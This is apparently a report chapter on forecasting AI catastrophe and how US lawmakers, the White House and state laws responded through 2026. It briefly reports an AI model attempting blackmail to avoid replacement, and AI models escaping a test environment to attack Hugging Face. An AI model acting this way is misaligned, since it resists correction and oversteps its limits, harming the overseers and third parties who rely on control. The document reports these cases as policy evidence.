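The combined Belief of several experts depends on assumptions, just as a pooled probability does. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each judgment is ignorance rather than evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32%.

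If the experts assign their remaining weight (85% and 80%) to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. The conflict is the total weight on combinations where one expert predicts catastrophe and the other predicts none, or $0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.29$. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of $0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.03$. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales what is left, for a Belief of $0.03 / 0.71$, or 4.2%. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

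These rules are for experts with independent evidence. When experts have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the geometric mean, which gives 17.4% for this pair if neither has any ignorance. People who study AI risk mostly read the same articles, so this version will often be more suitable. But an analyst who chose an unsuitable rule could report a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32% for the same two experts.

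The formula for probability also relies on the assumption that the unseen sides of the die have stars as often as the sides you have seen. Someone who thought each unseen side was equally likely to have a star or be blank would put the chance at about 42%. If you had seen none of the sides, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

Lohn accepts that the method can produce paradoxical results, that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. He also says high ignorance may lead to alarming Plausibility figures. That seems a serious problem for a minister with a limited budget, because almost any disaster that nobody has studied will have a Plausibility close to 100%.

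Official forecasters could answer the two questions in writing without doing the arithmetic. A minister would learn more from these answers than from a second and third percentage, and other experts could check them.

### Why words lose information

In 1961, US military chiefs privately agreed that a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion.

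Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then measure how much accuracy a forecast loses when it is put in such language. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions about world politics, rounded each one to the middle of the range that a verbal phrase would cover, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

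| Language | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official terms, from "remote" to "almost certain" | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because the researchers averaged percentage changes across questions, and a nearly perfect score can easily become hundreds of times worse and still be fairly good. The median losses were much smaller, at 1.7%, 55% and 142%.

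Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the seven official terms instead of numbers, but the terms are much less suitable for AI catastrophe. "Remote" covers probabilities of 1% to 5%, and the researchers also used it for anything lower. An intelligence report could therefore describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 as "remote", and its readers would not know that the two groups disagreed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman also noted that numbers improved accuracy especially for very rare events.

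When officials insist on expressing probabilities in words, better definitions help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists of probability phrases from evidence about what people understand each one to mean. Readers understood these lists better than those of the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. An agency could avoid misunderstandings by printing the numerical probability next to the phrase.

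### How officials respond to numbers

Many intelligence officials worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. For the hostage rescue, they read, at random, either that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site or that there was a 65% chance they were. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

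| Group | Effect of numbers on support for acting |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | Down 0.10 points, easily due to chance |
| 199 officials, one hostage scenario | Down 0.81 points, from 5.33 to 4.52 |
| 1,458 people online, three scenarios | Down 0.45 points |

In the group of 199 officials, numbers also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The results are good evidence against the fear that numbers make leaders reckless. It is less certain that numbers make officials more cautious, because the larger group of officials showed no clear change in support for acting.

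More caution could also have opposite effects in AI policy, because an official who becomes reluctant to act might delay either the approval of a risky product or a law that restricts it.

People had more trouble with numbers when they had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Officials who used percentages had 14% worse Brier scores than those who used verbal terms, though other ways of converting the words into numbers reduced this gap to as little as 6%. Those using percentages chose more extreme answers than they could justify. Among the better half of participants, the two formats did not differ significantly.

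Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

None of these studies concerned AI. The accuracy study used forecasts of events an average of 76 days away, and the experiments used scenarios with probabilities that ordinary people can picture. Nobody has shown whether a minister would react differently to "a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100" than to "extinction is very unlikely". Researchers could test this with a simple experiment, giving officials AI briefings that differ only in whether they state the risk in words, as a percentage or as "1 in 250".

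### What policymakers say they can use

Officials may ignore a clear and accurate forecast because it isn't relevant to any decision they have to make. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place from late 2019 into 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began.

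Most doubted that governments were ready for a global catastrophe, and several thought only a disaster would change this. In late 2019, a senior expert predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after something happened, as the US took terrorism seriously after September 11.

They gave two explanations for this neglect. The first is that budgets and elections reward attention to immediate problems, and officials who deal with the news and compete with other agencies for money have little reason to study distant risks. The second is that lawmakers, whom one interviewee compared to "single parents with three jobs", are short of time.

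The interviewees thought wording could make a real difference. A health ministry that asks the treasury for "preparedness" money must explain what the word means and what return to expect. One person said the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to terms officials already use. Another hoped that in a few years a four-star general would hear about such risks without taking the speaker for a "doomsday prepper".

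Several interviewees moved quickly from discussing the dangers to discussing what someone could do about them. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. One interviewee had persuaded a congressional aide to make a small change to the wording of a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress didn't really understand or care about the subject.

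Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people, found partly through personal contacts, and don't claim that they represent policymakers in general. The interviews took place before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue, so the phrase "global catastrophic risk" may sound less strange now. Policymakers probably have no more time than they did then.

### What forecasters say officials want

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute have advised US national security officials and presented to the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department. In their experience, the most useful forecasts are conditional ones about policy, such as how much a set of safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Prediction markets are poorly suited to producing such forecasts because traders have little reason to wait decades for a payout and can lose money by explaining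 their reasoning.

Officials also want forecasts from people they can cite. An anonymous forecaster with an excellent record may be more accurate than a professor, but is hard to cite in a government report. The institute's mix of recognised experts and superforecasters makes its results easier to cite, although officials still have to choose between the groups when they disagree.

An agency may also want forecasters to consider secret documents, which rules out a public tournament. The institute expects AI forecasters to help, because an agency could give them the documents privately and ask as many questions as it liked. The institute also thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, ideally from several experts who disagree.

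Secrecy makes these accounts hard to check. The institute says its work has informed important decisions at AI companies and government agencies, but that it can't publish most of the details. The institute also depends on funders who want evidence of influence. Its description of what officials ask for is plausible and fits what Nathan and Hyams heard, but outsiders can't yet judge how often a forecast changed a decision.

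### A model briefing

A short briefing is more likely to be useful if it covers a specific event and a safeguard the reader could adopt. The example below uses the forecasts of human-caused epidemics from the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity surveys. It gives the range as percentages and as "1 in X", and includes evidence on both sides, as Lohn recommends.

> **Risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028.** Experts think it is unlikely, but possible, that people will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. Median estimates range from 0.2% (1 in 500) to 1.25% (1 in 80), depending on the survey and what it assumes about AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3%. Their median was 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place,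 including a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These figures are expert judgments, not measured frequencies. The main evidence for concern is that by April 2025 an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The main evidence against concern is a trial, published in 2026, in which novices with AI did no better at core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial was small and used AI models from mid-2025. After seeing its results, forecasters in a later survey lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%.

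## How American lawmakers and the White House have responded

In 2023, 2025 and 2026, American politicians heard prominent warnings that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. By early December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law requiring AI developers to reduce that risk, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. But he had also reached a voluntary safety agreement with leading AI companies, and Senate Democrats, who were about to take control of the chamber, were debating how to regulate AI quickly.

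### 2023: a warning without a number

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading researchers. The statement included no probability or date, so people who disagreed about both could sign it, but a senator couldn't use it to judge whether the problem was urgent.

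Two weeks earlier, at a Senate hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs.

In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two to three years, AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. That period has now passed, and the evidence from virology tests and the laboratory trial with novices is mixed.

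In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licences for advanced AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI. The resulting 2024 "roadmap" called for $32 billion a year for AI innovation and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Neither effort produced a safety law. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

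### 2025: the vice president reads a scenario

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. In May, a month after *AI 2027* came out, he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

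The scenario had reached Vance, one of the few people who could act on it, and he took the question seriously. But it had no visible effect on policy. In its AI plan that July, titled "Winning the Race", the administration mostly promised faster construction and fewer rules. It also supported research on controlling AI systems. Vance may have influenced that part of the plan, but nobody has shown that he did.

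### 2025: a hearing about China

On June 25, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee on competition with China that it might be possible to build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Clark gave a date for his forecast but no criterion for resolving it, so people can still argue about whether it came true.

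The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by comparing AI to the space race and describing a new Cold War. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned that the US could fail if it let its fears slow it down. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, tried to distinguish the ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage from a second race, of "humanity against time", which exists because any country might lose control of a superintelligent system. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure that risk, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

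Some members of Congress evidently took the testimony seriously. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who thought it had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. The article presents this as reason for cautious optimism, but notes that Washington had a similar moment in 2023.

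The committee's leaders introduced a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models, while Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, was still working on a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values. A bill against Chinese software is much easier to agree on, since members can support it whatever they think about the risk of human extinction. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. It resembles Beall's proposal, but that doesn't show that the hearing influenced them.

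### 2025: "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He argued that the leading models had similar test scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths, whereas pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals behind. Sacks thought this competition would prevent any one AI or company from dominating. He called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", but accepted that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, saying that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

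Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, closer than they are in *AI 2027*. But in that scenario, AI doesn't take over most AI research until 2027, so the lack of a runaway leader in August 2025 was weak evidence against it. If a pessimist had given a rapid take-off by that date a 5% chance and a sceptic had given it no chance, an observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should afterward give the sceptic about a 51% chance of being right.

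*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented the post mainly as good news about the economy. Sacks's later arguments were less about evidence. By November, he was blaming hostility to AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the AI race. These arguments are compatible and all support the same policy, so if one failed, such as the claim that progress was slower than predicted, he would still have the other two.

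### Spring 2026: a model that could hack banks

The next burst of concern followed an AI model rather than a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at hacking. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, recounts a discussion soon afterward between members of a House subcommittee, company executives and academics. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to pay for safety research.

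According to thezvi's *AI #170*, Sacks and others intervened to stop a planned executive order on AI. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed one in June, which set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models and early government access to them. That month, the government also suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Trump opposed regulation, but he was therefore willing to act on particular models, at least when companies could volunteer or the concern involved foreigners.

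### September 2026: more than 10% within a decade

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, giving up his equity. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. In a post quoted in Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

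Coxon's statement gives no probability, since it is about what his colleagues think *could* happen. Hubinger's is a forecast with an event, a deadline and a minimum probability, but that probability is far above most survey results. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% by 2100.

Hubinger may know things about new models that those experts didn't. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton shares his concern, and called a 10% chance within a decade "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Still, a lawmaker who heard only from these people would have a poor idea of how much experts disagree.

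Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee. Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

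Other lawmakers were more cautious. Moran co-wrote the kill-switch bill but said that AI needed to flourish and called for "prudent policymaking". One senior committee Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because other members' staff would then not have to learn about AI; the committee could "do that work for me". Years earlier, policymakers had similarly told Nathan and Hyams how little time they have.

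The House had four working days left before the midterm elections. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson said fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to. Senate Republican whip John Barrasso didn't expect a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week.

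### What became of the proposals

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced, but the override had put off some safety advocates and Democrats |
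| Lieu and Moran | Require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced, without enough support for a vote |
| Sanders and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Promised in early September and unveiled on September 23 |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with Ted Cruz (Republican) | Build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Not yet published |

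None of these had become law by early December. Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee as members looked ahead to the next Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will expire in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The proposed superintelligence ban would cover more than superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it includes systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design a biological weapon. Depending on the exact wording, that might include some existing models, since Claude's attempted blackmail in Clark's example dates from 2025. The head of one AI safety group praised the sponsors for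 taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

The proposal for a select committee did better than most of these ideas, perhaps because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a policy. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called for one on September 29. After Democrats won both chambers in November, AI became an issue in the contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan". He suggested a select committee, outside evaluation of AI companies, and possibly a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves.

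Senator Chris Van Hollen has proposed a joint House and Senate committee, mandatory independent evaluation, and legal liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). Senate Democrats are debating how best to set up guardrails in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Even if they agree on a bill and Congress passes it, Trump can veto it.

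### From "hoax" to a voluntary pact

Two days after Coxon's announcement, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any", he replied. He worried that the US might lose the race to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

On September 14, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he put the idea in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election. Vance was also suspicious of AI companies' motives for requesting regulation.

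The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings as well-written tweets expressing a fear of data centres and change. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) points out that his department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was in a legal dispute with the company at the time. He was therefore not a neutral judge of Anthropic's employees, though he may still be right.

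Trump's staff were less united than these statements suggest. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*, describes chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as open to regulation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as opposed. Officials were also privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* report. Both accounts are second-hand, and people who talk to reporters about White House disputes often favour one side.

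Trump hosted the heads of the largest technology companies on September 29, thirteen months after his adviser called AGI overhyped. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Trump said AI leaders "have to self-police". Several companies agreed to install safeguards, work with independent auditors and stop their AI systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety. Kumar (2026) reports in *Trump's AI summit* that he also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

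### The best case for each response

Sanders accepted the warnings and argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. The best reasons to agree are that some of the people raising the alarm build these systems and that extinction is irreversible. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% might be enough to justify compulsory testing. But people who accept that the risk is serious can still disagree about what to do. Hawley's testing programme and Sanders's ban both respond to a risk of losing control, but the ban would give up far more.

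Many Democrats preferred to wait until 2027, partly because they didn't control either chamber, but there is also a respectable argument against writing a complicated law in four days. The forecasts allow a rough estimate of the risk added by delay. If the risk of extinction is 10% over a decade and the same every month, the risk in any four-month period is about 0.35%, or 1 in 285. That is alarming for an event that would kill everyone, but it overstates the risk added by waiting from September to January, because no bill would remove the whole risk and most of it probably lies in later years. However, the argument for waiting gets weaker each time lawmakers use it, and Congress has been putting off a decision since 2023.

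The China argument is the most substantial objection to a pause. If American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the world may get the same dangerous systems from developers who take less care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the US races ahead, 6% if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 15% if China overtakes it. With a chance $k$ that a pause gives China the lead, pausing reduces the risk if

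$$6\%\,(1-k) + 15\%\,k < 10\%,$$

which is true when $k$ is below about 44%. Anyone who also dreads Chinese dominance for other reasons should set a lower limit. But the answer depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. If Trump is right that the US is a year ahead, a pause of six weeks is much safer than one of five years. The argument also gives no reason to reject testing, which Clark and Beall both recommended while urging Congress to beat China.

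Discounting a forecast because of its source can also be sensible. Companies may exaggerate the power of their products or ask for rules that would burden smaller rivals, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to work on its safety. Financial self-interest doesn't explain Coxon's case well, since he gave up his equity. Trump asked why companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would do that, greed is unlikely to be the reason companies are asking for them.

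The anonymous Democrat's version is that extreme predictions damage the speaker's credibility. Most predictions of doom have been wrong, so busy lawmakers have some reason to distrust them. But if they discount every high estimate, a researcher who believes the risk is 10% has an incentive to say 1%, and lawmakers would then hear only moderate estimates, whatever the experts thought.

Failed predictions should count against a forecaster, or there would be no penalty for choosing a dramatic date. Sacks had some support for his complaint in 2025, when *AI 2027* was moving its forecasts later. It moved them earlier in 2026, and by November it judged AI to be ahead of its story. Anyone who counted the first change as evidence against the warnings should count the second as evidence for them.

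### Did the forecasts change policy?

Forecasts changed what Congress was talking about. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) traces the September "frenzy" to Coxon's post. But Hawley and Blumenthal had written their bill a year earlier, and the Obernolte-Trahan and kill-switch bills were also older than the post. The warnings gave the sponsors a better opportunity to promote these bills. Solender reports, for example, that Hawley and Blumenthal used the attention to press congressional leaders for a vote. Sanders and Casar announced their bill that same week, so the warnings may have influenced its timing, though a plan for a new federal department probably took more than a few days to develop.

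A forecast alone doesn't seem to have been enough even to get attention. In his newsletter, Clark describes a statement by about 1,337 employees of AI companies asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI. It came before Coxon's resignation and had senior signatories from most of the leading Western developers. But Congress reacted to Coxon, a single departing researcher whose personal sacrifice and blunt wording made a better story.

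OpenAI developers had reported that AI models escaped from a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the latest warnings to this incident. Hawley demanded details of the attack. The companies' promise at the White House to prevent unintended hacking addresses the Hugging Face attack much more directly than it addresses extinction. Van Hollen's letter in November also cited cyber disruptions and hacking.

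Company positions probably mattered at least as much as the forecasts at the White House. Amodei had called on September 12 for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Trump's agreement contained only measures that companies were willing to accept, and it has no legal force. In Congress, the industry's apparent willingness to accept rules removed a common objection to regulation. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the issue "so straightforward" because everyone, including the industry, wanted rules.

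Hickenlooper's letter mentions experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident, but it also discusses jobs, energy bills and water, and presents AI as a chance for Democrats to win voters' trust before the next presidential election. Those concerns might have led to much of the same plan without any forecast of extinction. A ban on recursive self-improvement is harder to explain that way, because it would not lower energy bills.

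The most plausible account is that the forecasts drew attention to existing bills, the Hugging Face attack influenced what the White House agreement covered, and the election decided who would control the agenda in 2027. The evidence is mostly timing and wording, and because these events all happened within a few months, it is hard to separate their effects by timing.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

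Researchers could start with the dates on which members of Congress co-sponsored the kill-switch bill. If Hubinger's and Coxon's warnings were persuasive, support should have jumped after September 8 among members in both safe and competitive seats. If members were responding to voters, the increase should be larger in competitive seats or in places where data centres are unpopular. The OpenAI incident came before the resignation, so a rise in support between the two would suggest that members were responding to the incident.

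Early drafts of bills would also help. A bill that gained a section on loss of control after September 8 would be better evidence of influence than a bill whose sponsors only mentioned Coxon in a press release. Congressional staff could explain the reasons in interviews, ideally held early, before hindsight shapes their answers in their member's favor.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly give congressional staff one of four short briefings: a survey forecast, an account of the Hugging Face attack, both, or neither. They could then ask the staff which of several real bills they would recommend. Varying the forecast among 0.4%, 3% and 10% would also show whether the number matters or whether any mention of extinction has the same effect. Staff recommendations are closer to a decision than most of the evidence available now, though they aren't votes.

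The new Congress's actions will provide further evidence of how much the AI companies influence legislation. The companies have already accepted voluntary audits, so a law that only makes those audits compulsory could reflect their influence as much as anyone else's. A law that imposes liability or a pause over their objections would be much less likely to reflect their influence.

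## How governments write the risk into laws and official assessments

Congress had ordered an official estimate of catastrophic risk before any of these warnings. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the estimate, became law in December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers who carried out the assessment declined to give a probability for a catastrophe caused by AI.

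Most other governments also avoid giving a probability. Their laws and plans specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe, or what an AI system must be able to do before extra rules apply. Britain does score the likelihood of emergencies, but its method leaves out much of the risk from advanced AI.

### The American assessment

The Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without specifying a death toll. The Act mentions "emerging technologies" rather than AI.

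The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also forecast, "both qualitatively and quantitatively", whether the risk will change much in the next ten years. Congress required estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

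The first report was due in December 2023 and came out around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. Its authors worked at a research centre that RAND runs for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Narayanan of Narayanan and Kapoor.) Their summary describes the likelihoods very differently:

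| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet that causes global devastation | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to more than 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

The supervolcano figure works out to about 0.2% over 30 years. Geologists can estimate it because past eruptions left traces in the rock. Willis and colleagues found little evidence of any kind for estimating AI risk, and they thought structured elicitation would probably fall short for such a new risk. They also worried that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, so they described how each disaster could unfold and where someone could intervene.

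Their caution about a single AI estimate is reasonable, but they could have reported the range of published estimates, as they did for nuclear war. Surveys and the 2022 tournament had already produced some. Members of Congress would then have learned that informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more, which "deeply uncertain" doesn't convey. The summary also omits the combined 30-year estimate, although the exception for unfeasible estimates covers only individual threats. Without figures for AI or pandemics, a combined estimate could only be a minimum.

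The report is also inconsistent about how the risk from AI will change over the next decade. According to the text, the uncertainty is too large to determine this with any confidence, but a table in the same chapter lists the risk as "Increasing", so a congressional aide who reads only the table will get a much firmer answer.

The Act requires officials to plan how to care for civilians in a catastrophe, but Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible disasters are too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic. They describe AI mainly as amplifying other dangers, including pandemics, and medical supplies would be useful in an epidemic whether or not AI helped someone start it.

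*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies, including the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor. It recommends regular drills and formal plans, partly because the US National Preparedness Report didn't cover AI risk. The next assessment under the Act isn't due until December 2033.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

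California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets a much lower and more precise threshold. In the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage. (Frontier models are the most advanced AI models.)

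*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the California law with Chinese and European rules. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

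The threshold in California's SB 53 is much closer to LEAP's "serious harm event" than to LEAP's global catastrophe, which requires 16 million times as many deaths as California's does. The median expert thought a serious harm event was 62% likely by 2050. A legislator can therefore support SB 53 while thinking that extinction is practically impossible.

Lawmakers could have added a minimum probability, but it would have been hard to enforce. Suppose the law applied only to models with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and two companies built nearly identical models. If one company's experts put the risk at 0.5% and the other's put it at 3%, only the second company would have to comply, so every company would have a reason to hire experts who give low estimates. A court would struggle to decide which estimate was right, because there is no measured frequency to compare them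 with. It can, however, check whether a company published its framework and, after a disaster, count the deaths.

Likelihood still matters under SB 53, through the words "foreseeable" and "material". These words are flexible, but they don't establish which risks a company should reduce first. A 10% chance of 50 deaths is five expected deaths, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is 1,000. Both could count as catastrophic risks, but a company might dismiss the second as too unlikely to be material.

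The size of the threshold is also a political choice, one that lawmakers could not have derived from a forecast. A committee analysis (California Assembly, 2025) describes a July version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version halved the number of people and counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

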